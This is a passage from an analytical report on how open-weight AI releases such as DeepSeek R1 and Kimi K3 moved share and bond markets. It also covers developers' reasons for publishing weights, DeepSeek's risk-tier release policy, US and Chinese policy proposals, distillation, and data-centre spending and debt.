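MiniMax is a weaker case. Its 15.6 per cent loss was not far beyond what such a volatile share might lose on a bad day for the whole market. Four days earlier it had been down more than 17 per cent during trading, with no new model from Moonshot to explain the fall, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax一度跌近19%* (2026). Pre-listing investors with over 48 per cent of its shares had become free to sell them on 9 July.

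Zhipu had more to lose from K3. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index until K3 took its place. In *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, Kimi is only the fuse"), 张 (2026) points out that both models accept a million tokens and that both companies aim them at long programming tasks. Customers could now replace GLM-5.2 with a stronger model and, once the weights were out, run it privately. GLM-5.2 was still much cheaper and faster, so K3 was not a better choice for everyone. The price difference also fits poorly with Taboga's idea of a new supplier at an existing price, since Zhipu lost the most and was charging less than half that price.

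张 puts more weight on Zhipu's finances. The company raised about HK$4.9 billion when it listed in January and had spent 94 per cent of it by the end of June. In July it sold new shares for another HK$31.4 billion, which it expected to spend by the end of 2027. Investors had accepted Zhipu's losses because revenue was growing quickly. On the day of the crash, they kept selling despite a rumour that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, up from $250 million in March for Zhipu's main service to developers.

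Zhipu's share price reflected investors' high expectations for growth. At the close on 15 July, the company was worth about HK$794 billion, or roughly $100 billion. That was about three times the $31.5 billion valuation that private investors had given Moonshot, a competitor that had annualised revenue of just over $300 million and was about to release a better model. Zhipu's high valuation made its share price very sensitive to any cut in growth forecasts.

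An analyst quoted by 证券时报 also blames Zhipu's fall on the new shares and the end of selling restrictions on 8 July. These probably made the price more fragile, but they do not explain the timing well. On 15 July the shares still traded at about HK$1,706, above the HK$1,588 that buyers of the new shares had paid. They collapsed on the first trading day after K3's release.

Zhipu fell another 19.6 per cent on Monday 20 July, bringing its loss since 15 July to about 48 per cent. Investors had further reasons to sell. On Sunday, news emerged that Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong within about six months, which would let investors buy shares in another Chinese AI developer. On Monday, Alibaba previewed a new model, Qwen3.8 Max, and its own shares rose, according to 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg. Chinese chipmakers gained too. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, rose as much as 5.4 per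 cent because investors expected competing developers to buy more computing equipment.

### What bond prices do around open and closed releases

R1 and K3 attracted attention because markets fell, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary release does. Björkegren looked at 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, focusing mainly on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays it, so the yield rises when the price falls. Economists measure small changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of 10 basis points lowers the price of a typical 30-year bond by about 1.6 per cent.

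Bond yields can reflect expectations about AI because they depend on how people see the future. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers must offer a higher return to attract their money. The same is true if people think humanity may not survive. Both extreme views of AI therefore imply higher long-term yields.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had tested this idea in 2025 on a sample of almost entirely closed models and found the opposite, that yields on long-term bonds fell around releases. The falls in 2023 and 2024 totalled about 1.5 percentage points, which is very large given that yields averaged around 4.25 per cent. In their model, this could mean that investors expected much slower growth in consumption than before, or that they were less worried about disaster and less hopeful of extreme abundance.

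Björkegren repeated the test with many more open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. His simplest method measures the change in yield from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, then takes the median for each type of model. Long-term yields rose by roughly 10 basis points around open releases and fell by roughly 10 around closed ones. For all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero.

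This method handles overlapping windows poorly. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, and with 47 releases in less than three years, the average trading day falls into about two windows. OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so their windows share 29 days. The simple method counts bond movements on those days as evidence about both open-weight and closed models.

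Björkegren's main method therefore estimates both effects together:

change in yield on day t = μ + Σ α(t − release day) + Σ β(t − release day) + ε

The first sum covers the open releases and the second the closed ones. For example, α(3) is the average change three trading days after an open release, and β(3) is the same for a closed release. Both α and β are zero outside the 31-day window. The constant μ is the usual daily change over the whole period, and ε is the unexplained remainder. When windows overlap, their effects are assumed to add up. Adding α from day −15 to day 15 gives the total effect of an open release.

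The results, in basis points since the start of the window, are:

| Bond | Open: day before release | Open: 15 days after | Closed: day before release | Closed: 15 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −2.8 | −4.5 | −7.9 | −9.8 |
| 10 years | +5.5 | +12.8 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| 30 years | +4.7 | +12.8 | −12.2 | −17.6 |

For 30-year bonds, the gap between open and closed releases is about 30 basis points, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The fall around closed releases is also statistically strong. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the normal trend. The gap remained when he used shorter and longer windows. It also remained when he left out individual releases, though it was not always statistically significant.

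About two-thirds of the fall in long-term yields around closed-model releases happened before the release day. Björkegren allows for this because news about a model often leaks. But to explain the early fall, leaks would have to reach bond traders, and matter to them, a week or more in advance. Release dates may instead coincide with other news that moves yields. For instance, Meta published Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, during the market turmoil over President Trump's tariffs. With so few releases, a handful of such coincidences could affect the results.

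If the pattern is real, Björkegren suggests one possible explanation, which is that open models might raise interest rates by increasing demand for loans. Large technology companies can pay for AI projects from their profits, but when a good model is free, many smaller companies may want to borrow to invest in using it. Another possibility is that investors expect open models to produce faster growth or greater danger, but this is harder to accept because open and closed models use much the same technology.

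Expected inflation, which rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, seems to explain part of the pattern. For inflation-protected bonds, the gap in yields between open and closed releases was only 15 to 18 basis points. None of the other differences between models that Björkegren tested explained the gap. The models' quality, how far they trailed the best model, and whether open models came from China made no clear difference to yields.

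His results for shares are much weaker. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the S&P 500 all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, the difference disappeared for the S&P 500, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Many of these estimates could be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that open-weight releases usually hurt technology shares.

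The averages don't rule out occasional large losses either. Nvidia's 17 per cent fall after R1 counts for only about 0.7 percentage points in an average over 23 open releases. Bond yields fell on the day of Nvidia's loss and slipped again on 17 July 2026. Both immediate moves were the opposite of the average that Björkegren found for open models.

### Why most releases pass quietly

DeepSeek's own models show that technical quality is not enough to move the market. V3 had no visible effect for a month, although its report contained the cost figure that later alarmed investors. V4, released in April 2026, does not seem to have caused a shock on the scale of R1 either, although it was a much larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights in its Pro version. When K3 came out three months later, both Choe and *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) compared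 it with DeepSeek's release of January 2025. The S&P 500 had only two losing weeks between the end of March and the week of K3, so V4 came out during a long rise. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out losses at individual companies.

The difference is probably because investors had come to expect strong models from DeepSeek, and share prices react to surprises. R1 had upset investors' assumptions about how much a leading model cost and who could build one. By 2026, another capable Chinese model had to do something more specific to change investors' forecasts, as K3 did when it overtook Zhipu.

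K3 also seems to have hurt the shares of companies that sell chip-design software. Moonshot reported that the model had used free design tools to plan, improve and check a small chip on its own in 48 hours. 证券时报 links this demonstration to falls of 7.9 per cent at Synopsys and 9.5 per cent at Cadence, the best-known sellers of such software. Both fell far more than the market. A closed model with the same ability might have had the same effect, since the news was about what an AI model could do.

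News that doesn't involve a new model can also move share prices. Investors linked a fall in memory-chip shares to TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a model stores about a conversation. If each conversation takes up less memory, data centres may need fewer memory chips, unless cheaper memory leads people to use AI for longer tasks. TurboQuant does not shrink a model's weights, however. K3's weights take up well over a terabyte, so some fund managers expected memory-chip makers to gain from its release. Micron, one of the largest, lost only 0.5 per cent on 17 July.

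Closed developers can move markets just as easily. Alphabet's stock fell about twice as much on the day Gemini's delay was reported as on the day after K3's announcement.

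## Why developers publish model weights and what could stop them

DeepSeek and Moonshot spent a good deal of money on R1 and Kimi K3, then gave the weights away. Further shocks of this kind depend on developers continuing to release weights, which they do mostly for commercial reasons that can change. By December 2026, DeepSeek had also set conditions on its own future releases, and politicians in Beijing and Washington were considering restrictions.

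### Who gains from free models

A company can profit from free models if it sells something people use with them. Free models lower prices mainly by cutting margins, so customers may spend less in total and still use more computing, which benefits the companies that supply it.

In August 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model that runs on a single graphics processor and that companies can use and modify without paying. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) sums up the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as "Free AI Means More Chip Demand". The extra demand helps Nvidia only if the models run on its chips. On 2 December 2026, 第一财经 reported that 14 Chinese stocks linked to Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen by the daily limit after an open-source release from DeepSeek.

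A challenger with few customers has other reasons to publish. Free weights let people try its model without a contract, and let foreign companies use a Chinese model without sending data to China. They also encourage other developers to build on the model. By August 2026 the model library Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, though a count of files doesn't show how many people use them. A strong release can also earn a reputation that helps attract investors and staff. An established developer has less to gain, because it loses a sale whenever a customer moves to its free model.

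Chinese developers also have state support. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another US House committee (2026) quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and says that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says that free models also make it cheaper to use AI in manufacturing and robotics, which produces specialised data that American developers cannot easily obtain. Both accounts come from American bodies that regard China as a rival, but they suggest that Chinese developers could keep publishing weights even where it loses money.

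### When a developer opens and when it closes

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out these choices mathematically in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their setup, a developer supplies a foundation model to a customer that builds an application with it, and a competing developer arrives in a second period. In the first period, the developer chooses a high or low fee, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness covers anything that makes the foundation model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation and tools.

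The customer decides how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model. More work makes the application better, and people use it more. If each unit of use brings in θ and c sets the cost of the work, the customer's profit is

(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η)

which is highest when

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c)

A lower fee and greater openness therefore both lead to more use, and the developer earns w for each unit.

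In the second period, the customer can stay or switch. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to adapt that model again, by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the experience helps. But whatever the developer made public also makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt, by a factor of 1 + η. Both developers charge the low fee by then, so the customer stays if

kQ ≥ η

This leaves the developer with three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest", the developer is fully open, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. Under "Defend", it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. Under "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which gives the customer more experience with the model and lets the developer be more open without losing them.

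One of the examples that Xu and colleagues use has θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. The developer's total profit over both periods is then:

| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When k is low, customers can switch easily, and trying to keep them costs more than it earns, so the developer might as well be open. The developer closes abruptly when k passes about 0.19 and partly reopens above about 0.24. Services like OpenRouter keep k low. A company that builds an agent closely around one model has a higher k, so the spread of agents could give developers a reason to withhold weights they would once have published.

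The model assumes that a developer controls the price of running its own AI model, but hosts can undercut a developer that has published its weights. It also treats competing AI models as equally capable and leaves out reputation and state support. It is therefore better at explaining why a company with customers to protect might withhold its weights than why Moonshot gave K3 away. Xu and colleagues also warn that a developer's observed choices do not reveal k, because marketing or a better model could produce the same pattern.

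### Developers that already hold models back

Meta's Llama models revived open weights in 2023, but in April 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights, offering it through its own applications and an API. OpenAI became somewhat more open when it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, but it kept its flagship models closed. Alibaba sold its largest models of 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as a service, while publishing the weights of many smaller ones.

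According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese developers publish model weights under new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If such a licence applied to hosts, the developer could take a share of their revenue, and the hosts would have less room to undercut each other.

If one company stops publishing its weights, that does little to protect the prices of closed models, because customers need only one strong open alternative. Kimi K3 still appeared three months after Meta's shift away from open weights. The pressure on prices would ease only if all the developers near the frontier stopped publishing at about the same time.

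### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek places each new model in one of three tiers, separately for each area. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the conditions:

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
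|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's red lines |

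According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall benchmark ranking does not decide its tier. A model could be weaker overall than the leading models and still reach L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also tests the weights without the filters that protect its website, since people who download the model will not have them.

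The policy doesn't ban the release of frontier weights, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to publishing. Because the tiers depend on what other developers have released, a strong open-weight model from Moonshot could move DeepSeek's next model from L2 to L1. The policy is therefore most likely to delay DeepSeek when it is ahead of other developers, which is also when a release would surprise investors most. A model like R1, whose main strengths were mathematics and programming puzzles, might still pass, although models that program well are often good at finding software flaws too.

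DeepSeek judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek assesses its online service separately, so it could sell access to a model while withholding the weights. Closed developers would then face a cheap competitor, but not a group of hosts cutting prices on the same model.

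Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed tiered releases of this kind in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank. They also identified the main weakness of letting each company decide, which is that one developer can publish a model even if another considers an equally capable one too dangerous to release.

### What China and the United States have proposed

A government could restrict many developers at once. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified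 licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Published weights would therefore stay available. New models are less certain, because developers would still need a simplified licence, which the government could refuse or delay. Until a final list comes into force, companies already have to register in advance any exports of technologies on the draft list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These rules could stop an open release while leaving the developer free to sell the same model to foreigners online, much as DeepSeek's own policy could.

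In the United States, the strongest proposals come from the House report of 20 November 2026. The Republican chairmen of two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote it after spending seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They compare these models to network equipment from China's Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that models would be harder to remove because anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

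Cybersecurity makes their case more urgent. The report describes an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The chairmen add that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

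*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations from the chairmen, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Most private companies could go on using the models. The recommendations are not law, and a ban on new downloads would not remove copies that companies already have. The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative. If it succeeded, customers would have a free alternative without the security concerns, and closed developers might lose more business to it than they lose to Chinese models today.

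### Who defends open weights in Washington

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that Kimi K3 compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. On 24 July, a week after Kimi K3 was announced, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed an open letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised the letter and counts 235 signatories by 2 August.

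Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories oppose "premature restrictions". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed developers creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared data and testing tools.

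Many of the signatories sell products or services that people use with free models. AMD, Intel and Dell sell hardware, and Together AI and Fireworks host models. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter does not ask any company to publish its best model. Anthropic is not on the August list. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls it the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier, and cites Amodei's argument that developers cannot revoke or update weights after release. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this position, because it makes its money from closed models.

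A general American ban on open weights looks unlikely because so many large companies oppose it. But the letter's signatories defend American leadership, so they could accept limits on Chinese models without contradicting themselves.

### How much open models depend on distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Chinese developers depend on American models for this, American companies could slow them down without a ban on open weights.

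Anthropic made the most detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI, Google and xAI have reported similar activity, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

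These numbers are small next to the trillions of tokens in a model's first stage of training, but later stages use far less data. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 800,000 examples before its last round of reinforcement learning. A few million good answers could therefore make a real difference, while 150,000 would probably matter less. Only Anthropic can see the account records behind its figures, and it competes with the companies it accused.

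The replies mostly defend distillation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that in talks that July, Chinese officials had called it a standard technique. The signatories of the industry letter agree that it is widely used, and want the government to use targeted measures against unlawful extraction. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

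In theory, distillation should help less with long tasks, because a model that learns from a stronger model's record of a task sees only the situations that the stronger model got into. If it makes a mistake at step 10 of 100, it has to continue from a situation that may not appear in any record. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total error from such mistakes can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length. Even without that effect, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks, if any mistake makes the task fail. At 99.9 per cent it completes 90 per cent, so a difference in accuracy that hardly shows on single questions can determine whether an agent is useful.

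Long examples also cost more to collect. At Claude Fable 5's price, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $200,000. The same number of tasks like the coffee-shop website, at $48.99 each, would cost about $39 million. A developer would need fewer of these tasks because each contains many steps, but collecting them would still be expensive and would be easier to detect.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a stronger model grade their own model's attempts at the tasks, so that their model learns from its own mistakes. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in this way. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks needs no outside model, but it takes a lot of computing power, which Chinese developers are short of.

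The record so far doesn't suggest that long tasks are out of reach for open models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, open models caught up faster on long tasks with software tools than they had on reasoning. Distillation may have transferred more than the theory suggests, or Chinese developers may have become better at training agents themselves. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about what would happen if American companies blocked distillation, and nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has the data to decide between them.

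Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could lead to a lag of up to nine months. Open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026. Five more months would give closed developers longer to charge high prices for each new ability before a free model matched it. Another shock would still be possible, because investors used to a nine-month lag would be less prepared for a model that closed it.

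## Whether these market falls show that AI is overbuilt

Someone who says that DeepSeek or Kimi K3 exposed an AI bubble may mean that AI shares are overpriced. They may instead mean that companies are overinvesting by building more computing capacity than future revenue will pay for. Or they may think the capacity will pay for itself but the profits will go to companies other than the ones investors have backed.

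Any of these can be true without the others. An investor who pays $50 for a share worth $35 loses money even if every data centre the company builds is profitable. If hosts of open-weight models take customers from OpenAI, OpenAI's shareholders lose money while the data centres stay busy. Share prices can fall in all these cases, so a sudden fall is weak evidence of overinvestment in particular.

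### Exposure, correction or false alarm

Christopher Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks cheap open-weight models reveal overinvestment. Days after K3's release, Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* reported his warning about American AI spending. He repeated it in the autumn, and 龙's *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”* reports that Wood expects cheaper Chinese models to gain market share and the credit market to end the boom. Klement reaches a similar conclusion from local AI, writing that if small models are as good as they seem, the big cloud companies are "wasting hundreds of billions of dollars".

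Such releases could also deflate the boom by frightening investors and builders into cutting back before they waste more. The Tribune's *Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle* describes how this could start. In a June 2026 report, Jefferies said the biggest risk to AI shares was a "sudden realisation by investors" that the cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic would not earn a return. Ron Hetrick, a labour economist, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* that AI had starved other industries of investment and that the sooner the boom ended, the better.

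Others consider the falls false alarms. Brian Colello of Morningstar did not change his valuation of Nvidia on the day of its record loss. Nine months later, the Swiss bank UBS saw no sign of weaker demand, and its *Tech earnings point to sustained AI demand* describes the large technology companies' results as good news for AI's growth.

The idea that these releases deflate the boom is the easiest to test, because the companies that build data centres publish their spending plans.

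### What the cloud companies did after R1 and Kimi K3

Meta and Microsoft published results two days after Nvidia's record loss in market value, which gave them an early chance to cut back. Meta kept its plan to spend $60–65 billion in 2025 and raised it in April. In early February, Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion, well above what analysts had expected, and Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion. UBS noted that by October Alphabet had raised its 2025 plan again and told investors to expect a "significant increase" in 2026.

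Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $250 billion in 2024. *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gives $383 billion for 2025, but that total also includes Apple, which spends much less. R1 did not visibly slow the longer trend. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure by the largest data-centre owners had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and that spending in early 2026 was within 1 per cent of its forecast.

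Kimi K3 came out in the middle of July 2026. Fitzgerald lists what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, in billions of dollars, as of three dates:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

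Some of the increase between January and July may have come before K3. But Alphabet added $15 billion to its forecast in the week after K3's announcement, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Microsoft made the only cut, which is weak evidence about demand because the company blamed it on other companies delivering capacity late.

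Because a large data centre takes two or three years to build, a decision in July to cut back might hardly affect that year's spending. Plans for 2027 are therefore better evidence, and they have also risen. In October 2026 the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 spending growth at nine large American and Chinese cloud companies from 50 to 60 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The companies might have planned even more without R1 and K3, but neither shock led to the cuts that a deflating boom would involve.

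Share prices put pressure on the builders mostly when the companies publish their own results. Alphabet's shares fell over 7 per cent in July when it raised its spending forecast, despite a record profit. *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026) reports that on 28 October they fell another 9 per cent in after-hours trading, after Alphabet missed revenue forecasts and said that spending would rise considerably in 2027, while Microsoft's rose almost 3 per cent after it spent $39.4 billion in the quarter, less than the $45.9 billion analysts expected. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 13 per cent after it promised lower capital expenditure in its 2029 fiscal year. If investors keep rewarding restraint, builders may eventually cut back even without another shock like DeepSeek.

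### What the spending has to earn

Analysts expect Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to spend $990 billion in 2027, according to 李, in *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求*. A company does not count the whole cost of a chip against its profit in the year it buys it. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If everything the four companies bought in 2027 lasted five years, the charge would be

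$990 billion ÷ 5 = $198 billion a year

The result depends heavily on how long things last. In a study of six companies described by 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, the investment bank Goldman Sachs assumed that 70 per cent of the money goes on computing equipment that lasts five years, and 30 per cent on land and buildings that it writes off over 15. Sceptics think AI chips may be worth using for only three years, because Nvidia brings out better ones every year. The $990 billion then gives these charges:

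| Assumption | Charge per year |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years | $198 billion |
| Equipment lasts five years, land and buildings 15 | $158 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years, land and buildings 15 | $251 billion |

These charges cover a single year's purchases. If the companies spent $990 billion every year and everything lasted five years, the overlapping charges would reach $990 billion a year by the fifth year.

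Azhar puts a year of spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion, a little over half of $198 billion, and the cloud companies receive only part of that spending. But some of the $990 billion has nothing to do with generative AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, all the cloud companies rent out ordinary computing, and Meta uses many of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta's return on those chips appears in its accounts as advertising revenue, so no count of AI revenue includes it.

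Goldman estimates the revenue that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would need in 2028–2030 to justify spending about $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. Depreciation comes to $276 billion a year. To earn 15 per cent after tax, the companies would also need about $164 billion a year in operating profit. Goldman calculates that return on roughly half the original outlay, because the equipment loses value as it ages. With running costs included, the six companies need revenue of $465–476 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over the three years. If the equipment lasted three years instead of five, annual depreciation would rise by about $160 billion, and they would need over $600 billion a year.

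They would need about $920 billion over the three years, or $307 billion a year, just to break even. That agrees with a separate Goldman estimate of about $300 billion in yearly AI revenue, which 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026) attributes to the analyst Ryan Hammond. Spending on AI would have to grow about 40 per cent a year from Azhar's $110 billion to reach $300 billion in three years, and about 62 per cent a year to reach $470 billion. Both rates are high, but AI revenue has recently grown faster.

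Some estimates are much larger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to pay for $500 billion of new data centres each year, and would probably fall $800 billion short. Bain's figures imply that a healthy industry invests a quarter of its revenue. Bain also assumes that the building continues every year, while Goldman asks only whether two years' spending will pay for itself. Goldman excludes a further $4.14 trillion that it expects the six companies to spend from 2028 to 2030.

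### The case that companies are building too much

The strongest argument that AI is overbuilt is that much of the cloud companies' future revenue depends on two customers who may be unable to pay. By mid-2026, customers had signed contracts worth $2.34 trillion with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle for services not yet delivered. According to 龙, Wood says OpenAI and Anthropic owe about half of this. That would be over $1.1 trillion, or about ten times their combined annualised revenue in late 2026. Wood compares the contracts to unsecured loans because the cloud companies build first and rely on unprofitable customers to pay later.

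The payments start only when a data centre is ready, so a developer can sign a large contract well before it has the money. *Small Is Beautiful* quotes an essay by a writer called Groundbreaker that compares this to American mortgages before 2008, which had low payments for two or three years and then much higher ones. Groundbreaker estimates that AI developers will owe $852 billion for computing in 2027 and 2028, whether they use it or not. That averages $426 billion a year, nearly four times what customers spent on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Developers can raise more capital or renegotiate. The cloud companies might accept smaller payments to keep a developer from going bankrupt, but they would then bear part of the loss.

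Free models make these debts harder to pay. Wood cites an index by the data company Silicon Data in which the average market price of a million tokens fell 52 per cent from its peak in May 2026, to $0.98. This average also falls when customers choose cheaper models, so it overstates how much any one seller has cut its prices. But for a developer with fixed payments to make, losing a customer to a cheaper model is as bad as cutting its price.

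In September 2026, a Jefferies report warned that local AI could leave some large data centres as stranded assets that would never earn back their cost. It relied partly on *Intelligence per Watt* for the claim that small models were catching up. It also used a measurement by Swerve Research Technologies, which tracks how long requests wait for Anthropic's servers. According to 李, Swerve concluded that the share of the servers' capacity in use was 26 per cent below its peak in January and February.

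This measurement is weak evidence of falling demand. Anthropic had been adding capacity, including a three-year contract with SpaceX worth $45 billion. If it doubled its capacity while utilisation fell by 26 per cent, its customers were using 48 per cent more computing than before. Waiting times also exaggerate changes in use. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with a single server, the average wait is proportional to

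utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

A server that is busy 95 per cent of the time gives an average wait of 19 times the length of a typical job. At 93.4 per cent, the average wait is 14 times the length of a job, which is 26 per cent shorter. Anthropic's system has many servers and Swerve may correct for this effect, but 26 per cent shorter waits would not mean that a quarter of the machines were idle.

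Jefferies saw another sign of spare capacity in Meta's reported talks in July to rent Anthropic up to $10 billion of data-centre capacity over two years. The talks suggest that Meta had more capacity than it needed, but also that Anthropic had too little. Most computing goes to long agent tasks that local models still do badly, which also weakens the case that these models will leave data centres stranded.

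### How debt raises the stakes

Until recently the cloud companies paid for most of their data centres out of profits, so a bad investment mainly hurt their own shareholders. They now borrow far more. Wood counts $229 billion of bonds issued by the five largest in 2026, with several months left in the year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The rating agency Moody's found another $662 billion in leases on data centres the companies had not yet started using, up from $152 billion at the end of 2023.

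Smaller companies borrow from private funds as well as banks. The Tribune's *Investor concerns over AI capex returns may grow* cites a Bank for International Settlements study with an estimate of over $200 billion in such private loans to AI-related companies and a projection of $300–600 billion by 2030. Lenders also bundle data-centre loans into securities and sell them to other investors. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such complicated structures are typical of bubbles, because nobody fully understands them until they fail.

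A profitable data centre can repay a loan, so debt does not show that companies are building too much. But when companies rely on debt, lenders can stop the building even if managers want to continue. So far lenders have not become very worried about the strongest borrowers. The extra yield that Amazon, Google and Meta pay over the US government rose by only 13 to 16 basis points between early June and the autumn.

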